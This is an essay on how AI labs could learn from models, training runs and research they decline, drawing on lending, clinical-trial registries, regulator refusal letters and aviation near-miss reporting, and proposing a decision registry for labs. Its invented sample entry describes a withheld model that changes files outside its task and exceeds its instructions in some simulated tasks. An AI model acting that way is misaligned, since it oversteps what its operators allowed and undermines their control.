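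Each developer builds and tests its own model and decides whether to release it, so comparing a rival's released model with one that a cautious lab withheld is not a randomized experiment. If the rival's tests were reassuring, its model may have been safer than the withheld one. Its harmless release would then be weak evidence that the withheld model would also have been harmless.

The harm itself can be hard to trace. Lambert (2026) wrote *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* after a run of serious security disclosures that people had named "Black October", as news arrived of a large theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Lambert warned that cryptocurrency thefts are a poor sign of new harm from AI, because the industry has been hacked so many times before.

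If rivals publish their work, it can also provide evidence about the training runs and research directions a lab dropped. Another lab's success with an abandoned method proves that the method can work, but a failure is weaker evidence that it can't.

### Loans approved at random

Lenders face the same problem as courts, but some have dealt with it by approving a few applicants at random. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) studied data from Monedo, a lender that normally accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. As an experiment, Monedo also approved some loans without regard to its scoring model. The repayment records for these loans represented everyone who applied, including people Monedo would usually have refused. Kozodoi and colleagues knew of only a few earlier papers with similar data, by Banasik, Crook and colleagues.

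A lender that tests its scoring model only on past borrowers can badly underestimate how many new loans will go bad. In a simulation with artificial applicants, such a test suggested that 1.4% of approved loans would go bad. When the same model was used on new applicants, 21% of approved loans went bad. Earlier versions of the model had already judged the past borrowers safe, so the test included few of the cases that the model gets wrong.

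Kozodoi and colleagues used Monedo's real loans to measure the probability that a scoring model would rank a random defaulter as riskier than a random person who repaid. A coin toss would score 0.5. Tests on past borrowers alone were off by about 0.12, enough to make a model that scores 0.80 appear to score 0.92. The researchers reduced the error to about 0.01 by including rejected applicants. They repeatedly filled in these applicants' unknown repayment outcomes at random, based on each applicant's estimated risk, and averaged the results.

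They also used the random loans to compare ways of training a scoring model.

| How the lender treats rejected applicants in training | Score on the random loans |
|---|---|
| Counts them all as defaulters | 0.668 |
| Ignores them | 0.798 |
| Adds estimated outcomes for selected applicants | 0.817 |

The best method gave a modest gain, and counting every rejected applicant as a bad risk did more harm than any other approach. An AI lab that recorded every withheld model as dangerous would make the same assumption. The researchers needed the random loans to rank these methods reliably, because a test on past borrowers favours methods that work for that group.

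Random approval works if the lender actually chooses at random and future applicants resemble past ones. The lender's own decisions may undermine the second condition. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses populations that change in response to a published scoring rule, for example because applicants learn what the rule rewards. A lender whose applicants change in this way would need to keep approving a few people at random, because the results of a single experiment would soon be out of date.

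### What an AI lab could try at random

The idea transfers well to shelved training runs. Reviving one takes chips and staff time, but that burden falls almost entirely on the lab, which can stop whenever it likes. Wei's lender also accepts some unpromising cases to learn from them, but it chooses them for their value to later decisions, whereas a lab checking its error rate needs to choose at random.

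The lottery need not give every project the same chance, as long as the lab writes the chances down. Take a lab with 60 shelved projects, 40 of them cheap and 20 expensive. It revives 8 of the cheap ones, or one in five, and 2 of the expensive ones, or one in ten. Two of the cheap projects and one of the expensive ones turn out better than the designs the lab preferred. Each cheap success stands for five projects and the expensive one for ten, so the lab estimates that it was wrong about

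2 × 5 + 1 × 10 = 20

of the 60. The standard error is about 11, so the estimate is very rough, and most of the uncertainty comes from having revived only two expensive projects. At the largest sizes, where a single rejected run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, even two may be too many, so the lottery is practical mainly at moderate sizes.

A lottery works less well for research directions, because the result depends heavily on who does the work. If a lab assigns an abandoned idea to a team that doesn't believe in it, a failure will show little about the idea itself. The lab could instead draw only from ideas that researchers have volunteered to work on, although the result would then apply only to ideas that someone still wanted to pursue.

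Releasing a model that a lab believes to be dangerous is harder to justify as an experiment than making a risky loan. A bad loan costs the lender a known sum, but a dangerous model could harm any number of people who never agreed to take part.

The lab would also learn little for the risk it took. If 30% of its withheld models would have caused a serious incident, releasing one of them would hardly narrow the lab's estimate of that rate. Releasing ten would cause three serious incidents on average and still leave a standard error of about 14 percentage points. The lab could not collect thousands of cases, as a lender can, because each loss would be much larger.

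Labs can still randomise less dangerous decisions. A safeguard that blocks suspicious requests will block some harmless ones, so a lab could let through a random sample of the mildest borderline cases while staff monitor the results. It could also choose at random which of several equally trusted organisations get early access to a restricted model, then compare their security with that of the organisations still waiting. Labs could learn from these experiments whether particular precautions are too strict, but not what a withheld model would do if the public had it. They can't learn that from internal use either, such as Anthropic's use of Model 2.

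### The estimated effect of Anthropic's training delay

Simulations and rivals' releases are little help with decisions that mainly affect when something happens, such as Anthropic's six-week delay to its next pretraining run. The declined option was to start on time, and the unknown outcome is when dangerous abilities would then have arrived.

The AI Futures Project used a mathematical model of AI progress to estimate the delay from postponing a model for six weeks. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the delay. The estimate is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues. During the six weeks, staff can still run experiments and improve the postponed model's design, with help from existing models.

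A much simpler calculation than the group's shows how much depends on this. If the new model would make research s times as fast as it is now, going without it for 42 days costs

42 × (1 − 1/s) days.

If the new model speeds up research by 6%, the loss is 2.4 days, close to the group's estimate. A 50% speedup makes the loss 14 days, and a doubling makes it 21. If dangerous abilities could come only from the postponed model, and no other work brought them closer, the loss would be the full 42 days. If another company is going to reach those abilities first, the delay at Anthropic doesn't change when they arrive.

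The group's other estimates use the same reasoning. Anthropic also plans, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Lifland estimates that following this rule throughout the coming period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A two-week wait can have a larger effect than a six-week delay because it repeats with every new model.

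Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the group's model themselves and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. This is a useful check on the calculation, but it is not independent evidence, because any mistake in the model would affect both results. The estimates also differ depending on which milestone counts as dangerous, so "2 to 3 days" means little unless the milestone is specified.

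The inputs have changed quickly. In August 2026, the group's most bullish member gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform the best human AI researchers before 2029. By November, after METR published its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, all the group's forecasters thought this would probably happen in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). METR's plausible range for the speedup was wide, and the value of six weeks depends on where the true figure falls in that range.

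In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that their earlier method for predicting when AI could replace human programmers had "huge weaknesses". It relied on the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, and nobody knew what length would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

Outsiders can check some of the group's forecasts against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared progress in 2025 with the scenario they had published that year. On quantitative measures, progress had reached about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. That is a respectable result for such detailed predictions, but it tests the forecast of overall pace, not the estimated effect of a delay. An error in the overall pace shifts the expected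 date both with and without the delay, so much of the error cancels when one date is subtracted from the other. An error about how much research depends on the newest model remains in the difference, and later events will not reveal it directly.

The estimate also covers only the date when dangerous abilities arrive. If Anthropic used the six weeks to fix a serious security weakness, the delay may have been well worth it even though it barely changes that date.

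The table matches the four sources to the kinds of declined option they can inform.

| Source | Training run | Release | Research direction | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment simulation | Only if the run produced a usable model | Common misbehaviour in chats; agents less reliably; very rare failures hardly at all | No | People would use the model much as they used the last one, and the simulated product works like the real one |
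| Releases and publications by other developers | If the developer describes how it trained a similar model | Misuse of similar abilities, often months later | If another lab pursues the idea and publishes the result | The other model or project is similar in the respect that matters, and circumstances have not changed much |
| Random trials | Yes, at sizes the lab can afford | Minor restrictions only, not models the lab thinks dangerous | Yes, if a willing team makes a serious attempt | The lab chooses by lottery and gives each option a fair trial |
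| Forecasting model | Effect on the timing of later abilities | Effect on timing, if the model would have sped up research | Rough guesses | The forecast correctly captures how much later progress depends on the declined option |

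## Registries of refusals and failed studies in other fields

Medicine, social science and aviation keep records of failed studies, rejected drugs and dangerous mistakes that the public would otherwise hear little about. These records are the closest existing precedents for a *decision registry*, a lasting record of the options an organisation considered, including those it rejected, written before anyone knows the outcome. But most of them reveal outcomes that somebody observed and didn't disclose, and a withheld model usually has no such outcome.

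| Record | Example | Problem behind it | What goes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study registry | ClinicalTrials.gov | Researchers published their successes and sometimes chose their main measure after seeing the data | The plan of a study, ideally before it starts |
| Published refusal | Rejection letters from drug regulators | Companies gave partial accounts of why a regulator had turned them down | The regulator's reasons |
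| Confidential near-miss report | Aviation Safety Reporting System | Crews kept quiet about mistakes for fear of punishment | An account by someone involved |

### Antidepressant trials as the regulator saw them

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had its own list of clinical trials long before the public could look them up. A company that wants to sell a drug must tell the agency in advance about every trial it plans to rely on and how it will analyse the data, and must later report the results of that analysis, even if they are disappointing. Outsiders could get the FDA's reviews of approved drugs, first through freedom-of-information requests and later from its website.

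In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) used these reviews to check what doctors could learn from journals. They searched for an article about each of 74 trials, which covered 12 antidepressants and 12,564 patients.

| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
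|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| All | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

The FDA judged 51% of the trials positive. A doctor who read every published article would have found positive results for 48 of 51 trials, or 94%. Most of the disappointing trials were never published. Articles on 11 others presented a favourable result as if it were the main one, and nine of those articles left out the result on the measure the researchers had originally chosen.

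Turner and colleagues also found that patients improved more on the drugs than on placebo, by 0.41 standard deviations in the journal articles and 0.31 in the full FDA data. In the FDA's data, the published trials averaged 0.37, so about 0.06 of the exaggeration came from leaving out unpublished trials and 0.04 from how the articles reported the published ones. If improvement follows a bell curve, a random patient on the drug does better than a random patient on placebo 61% of the time by the journals' figure and 59% by the FDA's.

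The comparison covers only drugs and doses that the FDA approved, so it leaves out antidepressants that the agency turned down, whose trials were probably worse.

### Public registration and its effects

The US National Library of Medicine launched ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000. It is the largest public registry of trials, according to *Update on the clinical trial landscape* (Gresham, Meinert and colleagues, 2022). Researchers describe the trial and name its primary outcome, the measure by which they will judge the treatment. Readers can then see that the trial exists and check whether the published article reports the outcome the researchers first named. The check matters because a study with many measures can easily appear to succeed by chance. If researchers test a useless drug on ten unrelated measures, there is a 40% chance that at least one will reach the usual 5% threshold for statistical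 significance.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for an effect of registration in 55 large heart disease trials of drugs and supplements, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published in 2000 or later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

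Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If the researchers could have chosen the main outcome afterwards, about half of the trials might have looked successful, which is close to the earlier rate. This is the best evidence that registration itself made a difference.

However, the later trials were all registered and the earlier ones were not, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less to add. The institute had also become more closely involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin accept that either change might have contributed to the decline, and they do not claim that registration caused it. They think tougher comparison treatments are an unlikely cause, because 60% of the earlier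 trials and 64% of the later ones tested the treatment against a placebo.

The timing also weakens the case for registration. Eighteen of the 25 later trials began before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov did not yet exist. Their researchers registered the trials before publishing, but some had probably collected much of their data before registering.

The earlier and later trials also measured different outcomes. Sixteen of the 30 earlier trials, but only 4 of the 25 later ones, used measures such as blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery, which are usually easier to improve than survival. This difference can't account for the whole decline, because the success rate also fell among trials that measured deaths, heart attacks and similar events, from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21. Registration probably explains some of the fall, but these 55 trials can't show how much.

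*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the earlier comparison on a smaller set of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. All 15 positive trials appeared in journals as positive. Of the 15 negative trials, 7 (47%) appeared as negative, compared with 11% for the older drugs. The journal articles exaggerated the drugs' effect by 0.05 standard deviations, down from 0.10 for the older drugs, and the exaggeration disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved.

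Turner and colleagues list a registry number for 8 of the 15 negative trials. Of those 8, 6 were published as negative, compared with only 1 of the 7 without a number. But 5 of those 7 tested the same drug, vilazodone, so one company's habits could explain most of the difference. Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major part in the improvement, but that lawsuits and publicity about antidepressants might have brought about much of it anyway.

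### Late and missing entries

Researchers were slow to use ClinicalTrials.gov until journal editors pressured them. In 2004 an international committee of medical editors announced that its journals would require researchers to register trials in advance. The next year, the registration rate rose by 73% in five months, according to Turner and colleagues.

A 2007 US law then required sponsors to register many trials and post their results. In 2020 Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre reported in *The Lancet* that sponsors had met the one-year deadline for posting results for only 41% of the 4,209 trials then due, and had posted results, on time or late, for 64%. The law allows large daily fines, but the FDA did not send its first formal notice of non-compliance until April 2021. Turner and colleagues blamed the lax enforcement on a lack of political will and put the uncollected fines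 at more than $5 billion.

The editors' announcement probably had such a quick effect because they could refuse to publish researchers' work, while companies that ignored the law mostly faced fines that nobody collected. But many journals that officially support the editors' rule still publish trials that researchers registered late or never registered. Late registration largely defeats the rule's purpose, because researchers who have already seen the data can choose whichever primary outcome looks best.

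### A complete list of social science experiments

In 2008, Turner and colleagues could not tell whether disappointing trials went unpublished because their sponsors never submitted them or because journals rejected them. Separating these explanations requires a list of studies that does not depend on what happened to them afterwards, and social scientists had one.

Time-sharing Experiments in the Social Sciences (TESS) is an American programme that runs survey experiments on representative samples of adults. Researchers submit proposals, and other academics review them. TESS accepted about 23% of proposals in the years after 2010. Its online archive lists the studies it has run, whether or not anyone published the results.

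*Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) traced what became of the 249 experiments that TESS ran from 2002 to 2012. The researchers searched for papers and emailed the investigators behind more than 100 studies for which they found nothing. They analysed 221 studies and called a result "null" if the data failed to support all or most of the hypotheses.

| Result | Studies | Never written up | Written up but not published | Published |
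|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null | 48 | 31 (65%) | 7 (15%) | 10 (21%) |
| Mixed | 82 | 10 (12%) | 32 (39%) | 40 (49%) |
| Strong | 91 | 4 (4%) | 31 (34%) | 56 (62%) |

Researchers never wrote up most null results, so editors never saw them. Among the papers they did write, the result made little difference to publication. Of the 17 papers with null results, 10 were published (59%), compared with 56 of the 87 with strong results (64%). These similar rates don't fully rule out bias among editors, because researchers may have written up only their most interesting null results, and some gave up because they expected journals to reject them.

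Franco and colleagues received 26 detailed replies from researchers who had not written up a null result. Fifteen thought such a paper had no chance of publication, even if they found the result interesting. Nine had turned to other projects. Two eventually published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples. Much evidence thus went unpublished because researchers lost interest, without anyone setting out to hide it, and the same probably happens at AI labs.

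Franco and colleagues could measure all this because TESS had a list of the studies before anyone knew their results, so failed studies stayed on it. Among the 106 published studies, 10 had null results, or 9%. Among all 221 studies on the list, 48 did, or 22%. Every study had also passed the same kind of review and met a minimum standard for sample size, and nearly all had used the same survey firm, so lower quality is unlikely to be the main reason the null studies went unpublished.

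Even so, the list contained no results. Franco and colleagues had to get those from papers and the authors' memories, and dropped 21 studies because they couldn't establish what the authors had found, whether the authors had published it, or both.

### Drugs that regulators refused

When the FDA decides it can't approve a drug application in its current form, it sends the company a *complete response letter* that explains why and may recommend what to do next. For decades the agency generally treated these letters as confidential, so companies could choose what to tell patients and investors.

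In 2015 Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA compared 61 of the letters with the companies' press releases. The agency had given 687 reasons for refusing approval, and the press releases reflected 93 of them, or 14%, according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* (2026). This figure may exaggerate the concealment, because it counts minor and serious defects equally, but companies also left out serious matters. According to the FDA, they did not disclose its requests for new safety or efficacy trials about 40% of the time. In seven letters the agency reported higher death rates among patients who had taken the drug, and only one of the matching press releases mentioned this.

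The European Medicines Agency was already publishing its refusals. According to Worst Pills, Best Pills, a newsletter from the American consumer group Public Citizen, the agency publishes a question-and-answer document on the Friday after the meeting at which its experts recommend refusal, and the full documentation two weeks after the European Commission's final decision. European law also requires the agency to disclose when a company withdraws an application and to publish its assessment if it has one. Otherwise, a company that expected a refusal could withdraw first and leave no public record of the agency's doubts.

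The FDA began publishing its refusal letters in July 2025, starting with more than 200. Wicks and Butler (2025) pointed out in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy?* that the vast majority were already public. All of the letters concerned drugs that the agency later approved, so anyone who studied only these would wrongly conclude that companies always overcome the FDA's objections.

In September 2025 the FDA added 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications to its database of complete response letters and promised to release new ones promptly. According to *Radical Transparency, Act II* (Wicks and Butler, 2025), this was the first time the public could read letters about drugs that had not later won approval. The FDA's page for the database, *Complete Response Letters*, argues that other developers can use the letters to avoid "blind alleys and common missteps". That is probably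 the main benefit for research, because a company that learns why a rival's trial design failed can avoid repeating the mistake.

The FDA released the letters promptly for about seven months. A law firm acting for an unnamed drug company petitioned the agency to "immediately cease" publishing them, as Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) reported, and in April 2026 the agency paused publication. In July it confirmed the pause, published 14 more letters within days, and then told Fierce Biotech that the pause was over. Some of the 14 were so heavily redacted that whole sections were unreadable, according to PharmaVoice, and only three raised clinical problems.

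In October, the FDA set out its plans in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026), which presents disclosure as standing practice, according to *FDA Releases Transparency Roadmap Outlining Disclosure Priorities Across Drug Development* (Studna, 2026). Less than six weeks later, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported what looked like another pause.

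The European agency is legally required to publish its refusals, whereas the FDA published its own under a policy that its leaders could start and stop. The commissioner who had championed that policy left in 2026. Publication also takes a lot of work, because staff must remove trade secrets from each refusal letter. Scott Gottlieb, an earlier commissioner, had considered publishing the letters but decided against it, and later said that the problem "was never industry objections" but the staff time needed for redaction.

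A regulator can also check companies' statements without publishing anything. In August 2026 the FDA agreed to share non-public information with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what companies tell investors. Studna reports that the Commission can use this information when it reviews a company's filings or investigates possible violations. This could discourage companies from misleading investors about a refusal, but it would not help other drug developers learn from the refusal.

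### Near misses in aviation

On December 1, 1974, an airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

The US Federal Aviation Administration responded by inviting people to report such incidents. But it also punishes pilots who break the rules, so they had good reason to distrust the invitation. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

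Each report form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA's analysts read the report and may call the reporter with questions. They then date-stamp the strip, return it as proof of filing and remove identifying details from the account. NASA adds many of these accounts to a public database and issues alerts about urgent hazards. This confidentiality does not cover accidents or criminal offences.

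Reporters also get limited immunity. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all of the following are true:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within ten days.

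This solves part of the problem that Franco and colleagues found among social scientists, who gained nothing by writing up a failure. A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude has a personal reason to report it quickly.

The same incentive is one reason the number of reports doesn't measure the rate of accidents or errors. Pilots are more likely to report a mistake if they think a controller noticed it, so the database probably contains too many detectable violations and too few hazards that break no rule. Reporting habits also change. Suppose pilots make 1,000 altitude errors one year and report 20% of them, then make 800 the next year and report 30%. The number of reports rises from 200 to 240 even though pilots made fewer errors. NASA warns users that reports are voluntary and that the totals give at best a minimum for the true number of events.

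The reports are still useful for finding hazards. If ten crews describe the same confusing chart, an airline can ask for a correction without knowing how many other crews misread it. The TESS archive, by contrast, lists all the studies but has little information on why any of them went wrong.

### Outcomes that nobody hid

Suppose a company considers 20 compounds, runs trials of 12, and applies to sell 5, of which the regulator approves 3. A study registry can show what happened in the trials, and the regulator can publish its reasons for refusing 2 drugs. But even if everyone complies, nobody learns what the 8 untested compounds would have done to patients.

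ClinicalTrials.gov includes some studies that never happened. If researchers register a trial and cancel it before the first patient joins, the entry remains, marked "withdrawn", usually with a short reason such as lack of money. Readers can count these trials and see why they were cancelled, but there are no results. Near-miss reports in aviation have the same limit. A pilot can describe a flight that almost hit a mountain, but if an airline cancels a flight because an instrument seemed faulty, nobody can report how it would have ended.

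A refused drug leaves more evidence than an untested one because patients have usually taken it in trials, but those trials may miss what would happen in wider use. In 1960 an American company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide, which was already on the market in West Germany. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly asked for better evidence of safety and later raised reports of nerve damage. By the time the company withdrew its application in 1962, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects, and it had harmed an estimated 10,000 or more babies worldwide. Kelsey's file records good reasons for caution, but the evidence of how much harm the United States had avoided came from countries that had approved the drug.

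## A registry of rejected decisions for AI labs

The main rules on advanced AI require labs to explain why they went ahead with a model. A lab that decides against a model may have to tell a regulator about the risks of using it internally, but it rarely has to explain why it decided against the model or what it expected the model to do. A decision registry would record both.

### What labs have to record now

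The most detailed requirements are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it promise to keep developing, using or selling a model only if they judge its large-scale risks acceptable. Otherwise they must take steps such as holding it back, restricting it or adding safeguards, and then assess it again. They also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, with a section on their "reasons for proceeding". The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, so companies don't have to file one for a model they never put on the market.

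Signatories must also keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessments and show them to the AI Office on request. Withholding a model as too dangerous would probably count, but dropping one as mediocre probably would not. Companies may leave this information scattered across their files until the AI Office asks for it. They must keep detailed documentation of a model, including its test results, for at least ten years after it goes on the market, so it is unclear how long they must keep documentation of a model they never put on the market. Following the code is optional, and the Commission's enforcement powers began only on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

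California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it makes a new model trained with more than 10^26 calculations available to outsiders for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California may therefore learn that an unreleased model is dangerous, but the developer doesn't have to explain why it held the model back. The law did not require OpenAI to give its reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra.

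New York's governor signed an amendment to the RAISE Act in March 2026, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) closely follows California's law, but developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version dropped an earlier requirement for outside audits. But the state office in charge may consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency, and it could perhaps use this power to ask about withheld models without a new law.

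Labs' own policies go further in some respects. Anthropic's, for example, requires it to review its past decisions to use powerful models internally, though not its decisions to withhold them. Outside auditors may soon see more, since six companies agreed to hire them by December 31 under the White House accord of September 2026, according to Reuters. It is not yet clear whether the auditors will examine rejected options, because the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until the end of January.

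| Source | Does it cover unreleased models? | Does it cover decisions not to proceed? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code (optional) | Yes, through risk assessment during development; full report only by market launch | Partly, as "key decisions" that the AI Office can ask to see |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, through confidential summaries of risk from internal use | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes, as in California | No, but the state may add reporting requirements |
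| Anthropic's policy and risk reports | Yes, for powerful models in internal use | No regular review of decisions to withhold |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Not yet clear | Not yet clear |

### Earlier proposals

In the closest existing proposal, *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), an AI lab would record every consequential decision before anyone acts on it. The record would state who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. The lab would later add what happened.

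An independent supervisor would read the full record. The public would learn that the record exists, who made the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what followed. A lab could keep the contents secret for a stated reason and period, but could never hide that the record exists. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want to include earlier decisions that lead up to a release, such as which tests staff ran and which incidents they classed as minor. A lab could begin all this without a new law or an agreement with its rivals.

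Their proposal is mainly about who is accountable for approvals. A registry of rejected decisions also needs a forecast of what each rejected option would have led to and a date for reconsidering it, and neither is among the items they list for each record.

Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, studied AI projects that organisations had abandoned or never built. They found such cases in less than 5% of the entries in a public database of AI incidents. Ethical concerns played a part in 81 of the 91 abandoned systems they took from the database, but in only 3 of 17 projects that practitioners in a survey said their organisation had abandoned or should have abandoned. The practitioners mostly mentioned technical difficulties, a lack of resources and changes within the organisation. The survey is too small to give reliable percentages, but it fits the suspicion that publicly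 known refusals make safety look like a more common reason than it is.

Most of the practitioners knew of no formal process for deciding whether to build a system at all. Many also thought their organisation would return to an abandoned project if it had more time or staff. Chappidi and Singh therefore recommend that organisations keep an up-to-date record of the conditions under which they would revive an abandoned project.

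Software engineers already keep simple records of this kind. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what decision records must preserve, cites a 2011 blog post by Michael Nygard about "architecture decision records". These are short files where a team notes a design choice, its circumstances and its expected consequences. If the team later changes its mind, it keeps the old file and marks it as replaced.

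### What an entry should contain

If labs could choose which decisions to record, they would probably record the ones that make them look careful. A lab should therefore have to file an entry whenever any of the following happens:

- It withholds, restricts or deactivates a finished model, or delays the release by more than 30 days.
- It cancels or stops a training run that it had planned to give more than 10^26 calculations, the threshold in both state laws.
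- It abandons a research project that has taken more than a year of staff time, or turns down a smaller one as too dangerous.
- Staff have used a model internally for six months and nobody has decided whether to release it.

The six-month rule is meant for projects that lapse without a decision. It would also cover models like Anthropic's Model 2, for which the lab could state that it never intended a release. The thresholds are debatable, but they should exclude ordinary small-scale tests. Labs can document those with less effort through automatic logs or, as Marin does, a page for each experiment.

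The table shows an entry for Larch 7, an invented model from an invented lab.

| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Number and links | 2027-014, version 1; entry 2026-031 covers an earlier delay to the training run |
| Trigger | The lab withholds a finished model |
| Option declined | Releasing Larch 7 to all paying customers on April 5, 2027, with the safeguards planned on March 10 |
| What the lab will do instead | Let 400 of its engineers use the model; give outsiders no access |
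| People | The head of products decided; one researcher objected in writing and thought the model safe enough to release |
| Reasons, most important first | The model changes files outside its task; it costs 40% more to run than Larch 6 |
| Test results | Larch 7 exceeded its instructions in 3.1% of 2,000 simulated tasks without safeguards and 0.9% with them; the lab's limit is 0.5% with safeguards |
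| Forecast of harm if released | Chance of an incident causing over $10 million of damage within six months: lab 20%, outside adviser 8% |
| Forecast of benefit if released | 2 million users in the first year; a 50% chance that revenue would be between $200 million and $400 million |
| Forecasts that can be checked | Chance that a rival releases a similar model within a year: lab 70%, adviser 80%. Chance that such a model causes an incident of the same size within six months: lab 15%, adviser 5% |
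| What would change the decision | A rate below 0.5% with safeguards on two new sets of tasks |
| Review date | September 10, 2027 |
| Later fate | Blank at first. Added in January 2028: "A rival released a similar model in July 2027. No serious incident known after six months. The rival had stronger safeguards, so this is weak evidence about Larch 7." |

The lab has to describe the declined option precisely, including the date and the planned safeguards, and report the test results with the same care. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that companies should report results both before and after they add safeguards. The earlier results indicate how much harm the model could do if someone got round the safeguards, and the later ones help show how well the safeguards work. From the 0.9% figure alone, a later reader could not tell whether Larch 7 was fairly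 well behaved or had a serious fault that the safeguards mostly contained.

Nobody can check the forecast of 20% directly, so the entry also needs forecasts about events that people can observe, such as a rival's release. Over time, these can show whether the lab or its adviser tends to exaggerate, but they don't settle who was right about the withheld model. A single result is weak evidence. The lab put the chance of six months without an incident at 85%, and the adviser put it at 95%. After seeing no incident, someone who had trusted both forecasts equally should raise the chance that the adviser's is the better one only from 50% to 53%.

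The registry includes a forecast of benefit because listing only possible harms would make it seem that nothing is lost when a lab decides against a model. A 20% chance of an incident might be worth accepting for a model that helps millions of people do their jobs, but not for one that is barely better than its predecessor.

The lab should add new versions of an entry without deleting the old ones. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (2026) examines three releases of the US government's public lists of its own uses of AI and finds that each changed the scope of the questions agencies had to answer. These changes make it hard for readers to follow a single system from one release to the next. AI labs also rename models and build several versions from one base, so an entry needs a permanent number and links to related entries.

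### Outside advice and the danger of keeping score

In the Larch 7 entry, an outside adviser estimated a lower risk than the lab did. A regulator might hope to learn from many such entries which of the two knows more. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) examines when this is possible.

In the model, a decision-maker repeatedly chooses between options while an adviser makes recommendations. An observer sees the choice, the advice and the result of the chosen option, but never the result of a rejected one. Either the decision-maker or the adviser knows everything the other knows, plus something that sometimes changes which option is best. Each wants only to convince the observer that they are better informed. The observer uses a *scoring test*, awarding points after each decision and picking a winner from the long-run average.

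A release decision resembles the case in which one option is safe and the other risky. Withholding a model has a known value, while a release may turn out well or badly. If the adviser speaks first, Babichenko shows that the following test always identifies the better-informed party:

- If the lab withholds the model, nobody scores.
- If the lab releases it and the adviser's recommendation proves wrong, the lab gains points equal to the size of the mistake.
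- If the lab releases it and the adviser's recommendation proves right, the lab loses points in the same way.
- The adviser wins a tie.

Suppose half of all models are good and half are bad. Releasing a good model is worth 10 points, releasing a bad one is worth -10, and withholding either is worth 0. The lab can always tell which is which, while the adviser is right 75% of the time. The lab can then win by releasing only the models that the adviser has judged wrongly, gaining 10 points on each.

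If the adviser can always tell and the lab can't, the lab loses 10 points on every release. It can at best tie by withholding everything, so the adviser wins.

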